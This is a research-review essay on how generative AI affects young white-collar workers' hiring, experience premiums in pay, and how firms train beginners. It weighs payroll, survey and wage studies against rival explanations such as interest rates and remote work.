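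Employers have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. Workers leave their jobs less often than they did in 2022, and the rate at which young people leave has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. But after 2022 a gap in hiring opened between exposed occupations and others. German factories adjusted in much the same way when they installed robots. In California, however, Hyman and others found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

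### Automating and complementary use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. The index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O\*NET and classifies them as automating, where Claude does the task, or complementary, where it helps the user do it. For example, asking Claude to write a reply to a customer is automating, while asking it what is wrong with a reply the user has written is complementary.

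Employment of young people fell only where automating use of AI was common. When an occupation's share of automating use was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ), employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for people over 40. Where complementary use was more common, employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster, by 2.4 points for those in their forties.

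This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, since there is no obvious reason why high interest rates or a hiring freeze would particularly affect young people in jobs where users hand whole tasks to Claude. But the evidence covers only one company's AI model, and Claude itself sorted the conversations. The tasks people readily hand to AI may also be ones that employers were already moving to cheaper software or contractors abroad.

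Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. They scored each occupation's codified knowledge by the formal education it requires and O\*NET's ratings for subjects such as mathematics and law. They scored tacit knowledge by required work experience, on-the-job training, and ratings for activities such as resolving conflicts and coaching. Employment growth for beginners was slower in jobs that depend more on codified knowledge, while growth for mid-career and senior workers was faster in jobs that depend more on tacit knowledge.

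The result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The result for tacit knowledge holds after that adjustment, which gives some support to the view that experience protects workers. But the tacit index relies on how much experience a job requires, so it may partly identify jobs whose employers prefer experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI.

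### How education changes the estimate

The study's largest weakness is that exposed jobs are mostly jobs for college graduates. In every occupation in the least exposed quintile, at most 35% of workers have degrees. Anything that hurt graduates in general would therefore look like an effect of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth in the most and least exposed quintiles, with and without adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. They used firms with records going back to 2018. The table shows the difference in growth between the two quintiles from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points.

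| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for college share |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

The adjustment halves the estimate for the youngest workers and leaves it only weakly significant. In the larger group of firms with records since 2021, the estimate shrinks from −19 points to −6, and the −6 could be due to chance. None of the estimates for older workers is statistically distinguishable from zero, with or without the adjustment.

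Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. The smaller figure is better if pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, or if employers wanted fewer graduates for another reason unrelated to AI. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure, and the larger figure is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as ends of a range.

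They found one piece of evidence that education is not the whole explanation. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, those most exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and a similar split appeared for workers up to age 30. However, in occupations where most workers are graduates, employment of young people fell whether or not the job was highly exposed.

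### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs was already changing at different rates before AI could have had much effect. During the pandemic, office workers could often work from home while restaurants and shops closed, so young people's employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. By November 2022, this relative employment had fallen back to near its old level.

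It has since dropped about 17 points further. If the pandemic boom were simply unwinding, the decline should have stopped at the old level, but it went on for more than three years. So a temporary boom is unlikely to explain the whole decline. A slower, more lasting change that started around 2020 could still explain it, and remote work is an obvious candidate.

The Economist describes two studies that found the job market for exposed occupations was weakening before ChatGPT. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, found that job postings in these occupations had begun falling before its release and had fallen as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones. Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues found that conditions for workers in exposed jobs were already getting worse too.

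The Google finding and the payroll data, in which only young workers fell behind, could both be accurate. Job postings reflect employers' plans to hire, while payroll records show who is working. When a firm stops hiring, its senior engineers may stay for years, but it soon has no 23-year-olds because the ones it employed get older. Payroll data could therefore miss a general slowdown in hiring, since employment of older workers would take longer to fall.

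### What national surveys find

ADP's customers are not a perfect sample of American employers. The study includes few firms with under ten employees, too many manufacturers, and too few restaurants and shops. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to new or small firms that do not use ADP.

The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile grew 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed one, a difference that could be due to chance. The payroll data showed a gap of 13.2 points over the same period.

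Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the disagreement between the survey and the payroll data to particular sectors. In professional, information and financial services, the two nearly agree, with a gap of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. In education, health and public administration, the payroll data show a small gap, while the survey shows exposed jobs growing about 25 points faster. Part of the discrepancy comes from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which altered the weights given to survey respondents. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap grows from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still about a third of the payroll figure.

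So the decline is probably real in white-collar industries but much smaller than the headline number in the economy as a whole. Later data from the government's monthly household survey are consistent with this. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 2022 with July 2025 to September 2026 and finds the relative decline concentrated among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs.

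Earlier versions of the Canaries study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, and those numbers still circulate. They came from a statistical model that compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm, so that a bad year at one company would not distort the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues no longer use that model for their main estimate. Its results are still in the same direction, but they now vary more with the choice of firms and data. The newer 19% estimate requires fewer modeling choices but adjusts less for what happened at individual companies.

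### Interest rates, remote work and weak hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and companies that borrow less tend to hire less. To test whether this explained the employment gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how strongly each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates. The occupations that respond most are often ones like construction, where AI can do little. Adjusting for these responses changed the estimate for young workers only from −17.9 to −17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. The test is weaker for software companies, because the interest-rate estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make physical goods.

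A 2022 change in US tax law may also have slowed hiring in technology, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid it. But the gap remains when the study excludes technology firms, and when it excludes computer occupations.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. If new employees learn less when their colleagues are at home, employers may prefer people who already know the job. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and the fall in junior hiring. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work weakens the link only a little, from −17.9 to −15.2 points. Exposed jobs that people usually cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, have also lost young workers relative to less exposed jobs.

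Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and judged seniority by a person's role, while the payroll study judged it by age. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a drop in the share of new hires who were young. Remote work and AI may also act together, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, estimating a separate effect for each could be misleading.

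The simplest rival explanation is that hiring is low for everyone. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, a series on new graduates, calls the low hiring rate a major cause of their trouble. It adds that the information sector employs only 2.3% of young college graduates, and that high-tech industries, which employ about a tenth of college workers, were coming down from an unusually rapid expansion. The institute concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weakness.

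A hiring freeze hurts newcomers most, because experienced workers already have jobs. It could also hurt occupations exposed to AI more, since many of them require a degree and so cannot be entered until about age 22, whereas a shop can employ someone from 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the same gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. The 18-to-21 group is small and its numbers are volatile, but their answer is reasonable. A general freeze also does not explain why employment grew among young people in less exposed jobs.

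### Comparing graduates with other graduates

A better way to deal with the education problem is to leave out everyone without a degree. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, does this by comparing graduates of different majors. It measures how exposed each major is by the jobs its recent graduates usually took before ChatGPT, then links graduation records to employment and earnings records that cover any kind of job. A history graduate who ends up in a coffee shop counts as employed, with low earnings.

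After ChatGPT came out, graduates of the majors most exposed to AI became about 5 percentage points less likely to have a job soon after graduating, and their earnings fell by 13%, according to the summary of *Graduating into Disruption*. More of them went into retail, hotels and restaurants, and fewer into information and professional services, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Hill (2026) in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*. People who had graduated longer ago were less affected. Those who graduated after ChatGPT came out changed jobs more often, which suggests they had accepted poor jobs and were looking for better ones. But the most exposed group had not fully caught up by the end of the data.

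This comparison weakens the explanation that employers have turned against graduates in general, because everyone in it has a bachelor's degree. It does not rule out a slump in particular industries as a cause. Earnings in the group most exposed to AI began to weaken before ChatGPT was released, and computing majors graduated into a technology industry that had hired too many people. Hill, who had thought it was too early to judge, now finds it increasingly likely that AI is adding to the problem, but accepts that nobody knows by how much.

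### Studies that find no effect on employment

Several studies of whole occupations have found no detectable effect of AI on employment. Bharat Chandar, one of the three economists behind the payroll study, found no systematic difference in 2025 between more and less exposed occupations in the government's household survey, according to the literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on actual use of Claude. It found no detectable effect on employment, though real wages grew more slowly in the occupations where people used Claude most.

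These results are compatible with a large effect on beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample. If their employment fell by 11% and everyone else's held steady, total employment in an occupation would fall by about 1%, which few surveys could detect. The decline in the payroll study could therefore be a serious problem for people in their early twenties but have only a small effect on the labor market as a whole.

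Evidence from Denmark also gives a reason for caution. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 paper by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, concludes that large language models have had small effects on the labor market there. These results may not carry over to the United States, and they predate the wide use of AI agents.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

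Measuring AI's effect on jobs properly would require giving AI to some companies at random and withholding it from others. Nobody can do this across the American economy, though a single firm can run a similar experiment on its own support agents. Researchers instead compare jobs that are exposed to AI with jobs that aren't, and the two groups differ in many other ways. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary published with the revised payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

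In 2025, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared firms that use AI with firms that do not. They found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a company that is already short of money may adopt it and freeze hiring at the same time, in which case AI may not have caused the freeze. A company that has not adopted AI may also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to reduce its need for them next year. The comparison could then show no effect even though the expectation of AI had reduced hiring at both kinds of firm.

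Firms that adopt AI can also take customers from rivals that haven't. The adopters then look healthy, while the jobs disappear at those rivals.

Comparisons between states have similar problems. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where they use it least. An effect of AI should produce this pattern. But the decline was also steepest, at about 21%, in the West, where the technology industry is concentrated and where other causes, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, may also have been strongest.

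The evidence is good enough to conclude that young people in white-collar jobs exposed to AI are doing worse than their peers, and that AI is a plausible part of the reason. It doesn't show whether AI accounts for most of the gap or only a small part. The case that AI is a cause would be stronger if the gap kept widening after hiring recovered elsewhere, since a general hiring freeze could no longer explain it.

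### Goldman Sachs expects layoffs later

Forecasters do not expect AI to raise unemployment much in 2027. The table shows the forecasts that Carbonaro reports.

| Forecaster | Average monthly job growth, 2027 | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | At least 137,000 | About 4.1% |
| Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters | 62,800 | 4.3% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 31,000 | 4.5% |

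J.P. Morgan's figure is already out of date. The bank assumed that job growth would continue at its recent three-month average, which fell from 137,000 to 47,000 with the November report.

In its outlook for 2027, published in November, Goldman Sachs also forecasts no recession and economic growth of 2.4%. Its economists admit that the wave of AI layoffs some people feared at the start of 2026 did not happen. They think the low-hire, low-fire market will last about another year, "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years", Lichtenberg reports. They expect most of the displacement to happen during downturns, as it did with routine jobs.

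The current lack of layoffs is weak evidence against this view. Briggs's upper estimate of 9% of workers displaced would be about 14 million people. Spread evenly over ten years, that would add about 120,000 layoffs a month to the current 1.6 million, an increase of about 7% that few people would notice in the monthly figures. If half of the losses came in a single recession year, they would raise layoffs by more than a third, on top of the layoffs caused by the recession itself.

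Goldman's prediction will be hard to check even when a recession comes, because employers lay off office workers in every downturn and will be able to blame AI whether or not it is the cause. The better test will be whether they refill those jobs once the economy recovers, which could take several years to find out.

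## Pay for experience and the training of beginners

If AI substitutes for beginners' knowledge and makes experienced workers' knowledge more useful, the difference should appear in pay as well as in hiring. American wage data show some evidence of this, but the pay gains from experience are small and may not extend to workers with decades of it. Employers also face a longer-term problem, because beginners who never get a first job cannot become experienced workers.

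### Wages in jobs that reward experience

The experience premium is the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners in the same occupation. Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated it for 205 American occupations and found a median of 40%. The premium is under 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and over 100% for lawyers and insurance underwriters.

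Across all 205 occupations, he found no link between AI exposure and wage growth since late 2022. He did find one when he let the effect of exposure vary with the premium. The table compares occupations whose exposure differs by one standard deviation.

| Experience premium | Annual wage growth in the more exposed occupation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 points lower |
| 40% (the median) | 0.05 points lower |
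| 90th percentile | 0.2 points higher |

The estimates lie on a straight line because of how Davis set up the calculation, and they reach zero at a premium of about 49%. More than half of the occupations have a lower premium, and in those greater exposure went with slightly slower wage growth. For the median occupation, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

The gains at the top are also small. An extra 0.2 points a year for three years adds about $480 to a salary of $80,000. Some of that may not be a raise, because average pay in an occupation goes up when employers hire fewer beginners, especially where beginners earn much less than their colleagues. Suppose beginners fall from 20% to 18% of an occupation over three years. If experienced workers earn twice as much as beginners, average pay rises by 1.1%, or nearly 0.4% a year. If they earn only 10% more, it rises by 0.2%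 in total. Weak hiring could therefore produce Davis's pattern without any experienced worker earning more. He compares occupations and does not follow individual workers, so he cannot rule this out.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) reports less favorable results. It compares occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 10th. Pay in the more exposed occupations fell by 4.9% relative to the less exposed ones, and starting pay fell by 10.8%. The larger fall for new hires fits Davis's account, but the overall fall does not fit his finding that exposure made no difference on average. The two studies use different wage data, and neither is conclusive.

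### What a year of schooling or experience is worth

A second way to test whether experience has gained value is to compare workers in the same occupation. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) estimated how much pay rises with each extra year of schooling or experience, and whether either amount changed after ChatGPT came out.

They start from a model in which a worker's pay is proportional to what she produces, and what she produces depends on codified knowledge and on knowledge from practice:

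$$\text{pay} \propto F(E + M,\; T)$$

Here *E* is the codified knowledge a worker learned at school, *M* is the codified knowledge that AI supplies, *T* is what she has learned through practice, and *F* is the rule that combines them. *E* and *M* are added together, so AI can substitute for schooling. Suppose one worker has 10 units of codified knowledge from school, 25% more than her colleague, who has 8. If AI gives each of them another 30 units, she has 40 and he has 38, and her advantage shrinks to about 5%. Both may be more productive than before, but her extra schooling now makes less difference.

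Knowledge from practice can become more valuable for the same reason. A lawyer who can find any precedent in seconds gains more from knowing which ones a particular judge will find persuasive. This part of the model works only if codified knowledge and knowledge from practice make each other more useful, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume but do not test. They expect the gain to be largest early in a career, when people learn fastest from practice.

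The model also allows some experience to lose its value. An analyst may have spent twenty years becoming quick at building spreadsheets by hand, and that skill is worth little once AI builds them. Such losses grow over a career, while each further year of practice teaches less. In the model, AI can therefore raise the value of an extra year of experience for younger workers and lower it for older ones.

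To check this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a US government survey covering January 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, such as lawyers, financial managers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers and waiters. The estimates are in log points, and one log point is about 1% of pay.

| One more year of | Change in how much it adds to pay in exposed occupations, relative to unexposed ones |
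|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55 |
| Experience, for someone with 3 years | +0.26 |
| Experience, for someone with 15 years | No significant change |
| Experience, for someone with 25 years | −0.12 |

Before ChatGPT, each year of schooling in the exposed occupations was associated with about 7.5 log points more pay. Four years of college were therefore associated with about 30 log points more pay, compared with about 28 now. Catrinescu cites a separate estimate by Azar and colleagues that also shows a decline. Across the United States, graduates' pay advantage over other workers has fallen from about 87% to 78% since 2022, and the automation of tasks in AI-exposed occupations explains about 28% of the fall.

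Each figure for experience measures how much the next year adds to a worker's pay, not the pay itself. The fall of 0.12 at 25 years therefore does not mean that veterans now earn less than people in mid-career. Adding up the changes at each year of experience shows that the pay gap between a beginner and someone with 25 years' experience has widened by about 2.4 log points, while the gap between someone with 18 years and someone with 25 has narrowed by about 0.4.

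Experience has reduced workers' pay losses but not eliminated them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a college graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earns about 3.2% less than she would have if pay there had moved as it did in unexposed occupations. Their estimates imply a loss of about 6% for a graduate who is just starting and about 3.5% for one with 25 years' experience. Most of the reduction comes from the first ten years or so of experience.

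These results support the view that early experience has gained value. They give less support to people who rely on having done a job the same way for a long time, but they don't show directly that old methods are the problem, because the survey doesn't record what people practiced. Experience here means years since leaving school, so a 45-year-old graduate who became a programmer last year counts as having 23 years of it.

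Levy Yeyati and colleagues' finding that the value of schooling fell passes most of their checks. The fall does not appear when they test January 2020 as a false start date, and it remains when they leave out computer occupations. The main difficulty is that the Census Bureau, which hides the exact pay of the survey's highest earners, changed how it does so in 2023. When the researchers treat the bureau's replacement values as real wages, the estimate shrinks to −0.09. When they apply the old pay cap to every year, which is the fairer comparison, it is −0.53.

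The results for experience are less certain. With a more flexible curve, the late-career decline is close to zero at 25 years of experience and becomes clear only at 30 to 35. Replacing the original exposure index with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues makes the early-career gain much weaker, but the late-career decline remains. Employers are also hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, so those who still have jobs there may be unusually able, which could make the first few years of experience look more valuable than they are.

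### Managers expect to hire fewer experienced people too

If AI makes experienced workers more valuable, employers should want more of them. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, predicted this before running their survey. Between June and August 2026, they asked managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing, information technology and business services how AI would affect their firm's hiring over the next two years.

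| Type of worker | Fewer hires | No effect | More hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 31.3% | 63% | 5.5% |
| Experienced workers | 24.9% | 65% | 10.1% |

Managers were more pessimistic about beginners, but about two and a half times as many expected to hire fewer experienced people as expected to hire more. The prediction was wrong. In these firms, AI seems to be reducing demand for experienced people too, but by less than it is reducing demand for beginners.

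The survey counts firms, not jobs, so a few firms that hire heavily could outweigh many that cut back slightly. Business conditions also affect the answers. Among firms whose sales had fallen and were likely to keep falling, 41% expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people, compared with 23% of firms with mixed or steady sales. Some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

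Hiring plans matter more to experienced people who lose their jobs than to those who keep them. But weak hiring can eventually hold down wages for people who stay in their jobs too, because an employee's pay depends partly on what other firms would offer her. American data collected by Catrinescu are mixed on demand for experienced workers. In May 2026, the job site Indeed had 14.7% more advertisements for senior jobs than a year earlier and 7.5% fewer for entry-level ones. Yet people with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, more than any other group. Some of them had presumably failed to find senior work, and they were competing with beginners.

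### How beginners used to pay for their training

Most white-collar workers learn judgment by doing simple tasks for a few years alongside people who already have it. Davis expects firms to find this training too expensive once AI does the simple tasks. He adds that leaving beginners out cannot work in the long run, because experienced workers eventually retire.

Each firm still has a reason to let others do the training. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm gains little from teaching general skills, because a rival can hire the worker away once she has them. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains that professional firms got around this by billing clients for beginners' work. A law firm could charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, and those fees covered the cost of training her. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm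 has to pay for her training itself and may then lose her.

Garicano and Rayo model this bargain formally in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI affects it in two opposite ways. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an article based on an interview with Rayo, calls them a rising floor and a rising ceiling. The floor is what AI can do alone, and a trainee whose skills fall below it has nothing an employer would pay for. The ceiling is what a fully trained person can do with AI's help. A higher ceiling gives a trainee more to learn and makes her more profitable in the later years of her training.

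In the model, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ceiling is more than about 2.72 times the floor. That number is the mathematical constant *e*, and a simplified version of the model shows where it comes from. Suppose a trainee works for little more than her keep and can leave at any time to sell whatever she has learned so far. To keep her, the firm has to teach her fast enough that waiting is worthwhile. If both sides discount the future by 10% a year, her output has to grow by 10% a year. Growth and discounting then cancel out, and in today's money every year of training is worth as much to the firm as the first:

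$$\text{firm's gain} = \text{starting output} \times \text{years of training}$$

The firm wants a long training period, but a longer one requires starting the trainee at a lower level so that there is enough left to teach. If a fully trained worker produces 100 a year, the firm does best by starting the trainee at about 37 and keeping her for ten years, during which her output grows by a factor of *e*. If AI alone can produce more than 37, she has to start higher and finish sooner.

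| AI alone | Fully trained worker with AI | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 100 | 2.72 or more | 10 | 368 |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 6.9 | 347 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |
| 80 | 240 | 3 | 10 | 883 |

Falling below the threshold does little harm at first. At a ratio of 2 the firm still gains 94% as much as before, but at 1.25 it gains less than half, and the cost of a senior colleague's time could easily exceed that gain. The last row shows that AI can do most of a trainee's old work without ending her career if it also makes experts far more productive.

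Nobody has published reliable ratios for real occupations, so the model cannot yet predict which careers are at risk. It also assumes that firms train beginners only for their output. But a firm that needs people to take over its clients or become partners may accept a loss on training for years.

### Learning from worse teachers

Firms could keep hiring just as many beginners and still pass on less expertise. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn tacit knowledge from the expert they work with and become exactly as skilled as she is. In the model, the best experts attract more applicants than they can take. Beginners have no savings and can't borrow against their future knowledge, so they can offer only their work in exchange for a place.

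When machines take over some of the work beginners do, each top expert needs fewer beginners. Suppose an outstanding tax lawyer used to take on four and now takes on three. The fourth finds a job with a weaker lawyer, learns less, and later teaches less to her own trainees. Employment has not changed, but the best methods spread more slowly.

Output rises at once in this model, because machines are more productive than beginners at the tasks they take over, and the loss comes later. With the numbers that Ide uses to illustrate the model, the comparison with an economy that never automated these tasks is

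$$\frac{\text{output with automation}}{\text{output without it}} \approx 1.68 \times 0.84^{t}$$

where *t* counts periods of about ten years. Output jumps by 68%, but the advantage is down to 19% after two periods and has disappeared after three. These are not forecasts, but they show how a firm could be right to celebrate its productivity gains while the next generation's skills are getting worse.

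The result can reverse if AI saves a top expert enough supervision time, because she can then run more projects and may take on more beginners in total. New tasks that need people would also increase the number of beginners she trains. Ide thinks the early evidence on junior hiring fits displacement better, but direct evidence about who trains whom is thin and consists mainly of news reports that graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

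In Catrinescu's model, firms cut junior staff first, with a low point around 2027, and later shift from senior staff back toward juniors. This happens because AI takes on more of the work that used to need a senior, so a junior using AI can do it at about a third of the cost. The junior share of staff then rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. The firm also trains too few new seniors, because people develop judgment only on work that AI does not do, and that work is shrinking. Output does not fall until 2032, but the loss reaches 9% by 2050. Those dates depend on how quickly AI absorbs expertise, which nobody has measured, but the long delay is plausible and gives managers little reason to act early.

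A shortage of experienced people would push up their pay, which would encourage firms and beginners to invest in training again. The new training would take effect slowly, since an expert may take ten years to train, and it might be unnecessary if AI has learned the experts' skills by then. The training problem is therefore most serious if AI becomes good enough to replace beginners but still depends on experienced people for a long time afterwards.

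### The loss of shared knowledge

People who work out problems for themselves also add to shared knowledge. An accountant who spends a day working out how a new tax rule affects one client learns something about the rule itself, and she may tell her colleagues or write about it. If an AI agent gives her the answer for that client, she saves a day but learns nothing about the rule that she could share.

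*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which AI agents reduce the general knowledge people share. A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how tax rules work, and knowledge of the particular case, and people gain some of each through effort. AI agents supply knowledge of the particular case, so people make less effort and add less to general knowledge. Each person's choice is sensible, because the general knowledge she would have added mostly benefits others. But people who understand the general rules learn more from each case, so as shared knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less worthwhile and people try even less.

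In the worst outcome, general knowledge disappears entirely, even though everyone still receives accurate personal advice. This can happen only if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort a lot in response. More accurate AI can then leave people worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

Some beginners already face incentives like those in the model. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that students who take time to master a subject can fall behind classmates who use AI to produce more. Employers often judge potential by early output, such as the number of briefs a young lawyer writes, so even a very able beginner may do better in the short run by not learning.

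The evidence for a collapse in general knowledge is much weaker than the evidence for the incentives. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this with a version of their model in which AI generates some new data. General knowledge then falls to a low level but not to zero, as long as AI's data are not a perfect substitute for human discovery. If AI could replace human discovery entirely, the argument would fail, though beginners would still have no way to become experts.

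The MIT Stone Center describes the model's remedy as a temporary ban on AI agents while people rebuild shared knowledge, followed by a permanent limit on how accurate the agents may be. This is hard to imagine in practice, because few patients or clients would accept deliberately worse advice so that professionals had a reason to study. Better sharing of what people learn would be easier to defend, and it never does harm in the model.

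### Who could pay for training

Proposals for replacing the old bargain have to deal with two separate problems: who will pay for training that no longer covers its own cost, and how beginners will get work that teaches them.

Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after their training. This is close to the old bargain, except that trainees repay the firm after training instead of during it. But a trained worker can leave unless the contract ties her to the firm, and a contract strict enough to do that could trap people in bad jobs. The proposal also puts the whole cost on beginners, whose pay in exposed occupations has already fallen most.

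Governments could pay instead. Garicano gives the example of Singapore's SkillsFuture program, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. In the law-firm example, if a trainee costs $80,000 a year and produces $30,000 of work that AI could not have done, the firm loses $50,000. With a 90% refund, her wages cost the firm $8,000 and it gains $22,000. But the government would also pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, and it would pay for time spent in training whether or not the trainee gains any judgment. Garicano offers the program as a way to improve firms' incentives and gives no results for the people trained.

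He also suggests that competing firms could share the cost of a joint training scheme. That would deal with poaching, since a rival that hires a trained worker would already have helped pay for the training. But a firm that stays out could still hire the graduates, so the scheme would need either nearly all the large employers in a field to join or a legal duty to contribute.

In *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, Soundararajan, a professor at the University of Bath, asks employers to keep delegating to juniors even when AI is faster, and recommends two-way mentoring, in which juniors teach new tools and seniors teach judgment. This is sensible advice for a firm that expects to keep its staff, but a firm that expects to lose them would be training workers for its competitors, which is the problem Becker described.

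### Real work, simulated practice and AI tutors

The best evidence on what kind of practice works comes from *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), an article by the Inter-American Development Bank. The bank has supported "finishing schools" in Latin America and the Caribbean, in which governments and companies jointly train young people for jobs in service industries. It reports better outcomes when employers help design the course, trainees do real tasks instead of simulated exercises, and instructors judge them on what they can do. The bank is summarizing evidence on a kind of program it promotes. These programs prepare people for first jobs, and the evidence does not show whether the trainees had better judgment ten years later.

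Simulations are still useful, though the finding is a reason not to rely on them alone. Experts' unspoken knowledge can be turned into a course, as it was for the nurses who learned to recognize infections in premature babies. Simulated cases also give quick feedback, which many real jobs do not. They are probably most useful where researchers have already identified the signs that experts rely on, and less useful where a beginner has to learn how a particular client behaves.

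AI could provide some of the teaching. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in a classroom that used active-learning methods. The tutor made students work through the reasoning themselves instead of simply giving them the answer. The researchers tested the students right after the lessons, so the trial does not show whether they remembered the material or could use it later without help. In the call-center study, agents kept some of their gains when the AI tool broke down, which is better evidence that people can learn from AI while working. But those agents were learning to handle support chats, and medical educators worry about "never-skilling," in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never develop the skill.

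The difference may be whether the trainee has to commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. A hospital could ask a junior radiologist to read each scan first and then compare her reading with the AI's. This takes longer than showing her the AI's reading first, so the hospital would lose some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

Universities could also raise students' skills before they start work. Rayo wants them to teach broad principles that help people direct AI and judge its output, while the IDB favors more supervised work experience. The wage data give some reason to prefer the IDB's approach, because a year of schooling now adds less to pay in occupations exposed to AI. Schools that mostly add textbook knowledge would be teaching what AI already supplies.

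### Redesigning the first job

Employers could also change what beginners do. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a career path for call-center workers, who would start as front-line agents, move on to difficult cases, then check the quality of AI's work, design its conversations and finally supervise operations. Beginners would practice on AI's output instead of on customers' calls. It is unclear whether firms will pay for this or hire fewer people.

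Checking AI's work is a hard first job for beginners because it requires judgment they lack. Garicano describes a "supervision threshold" above which people can spot a subtle security flaw in AI's code or an invented fact in its report. People below it compete with AI and can't supervise it. A beginner who approves work she doesn't understand learns little and is unlikely to catch mistakes. At least at first, she would need a senior colleague to go over her checks, which again costs money.

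An experiment in Rost and Stephany's survey makes redesign look more promising. The researchers asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra staff and say how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Half, chosen at random, read about standardized tasks such as data maintenance and simple research. The others read about entry-level tasks that need judgment and knowledge of the situation, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 5, average willingness to use AI was about 3.2 for the standardized tasks and about half a point lower for the tasks that need judgment.

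Managers were answering a hypothetical question, and even with a half-point difference, many were still willing to use AI for the harder work. But the result suggests that whether firms hire beginners depends partly on the work beginners do, which employers and schools can change. Employers may respond, though, by asking for people who can already do the harder tasks. Rost and Stephany cite a study of software job advertisements by Westby and others, which found that employers asked for more experience in the remaining junior positions after ChatGPT came out.

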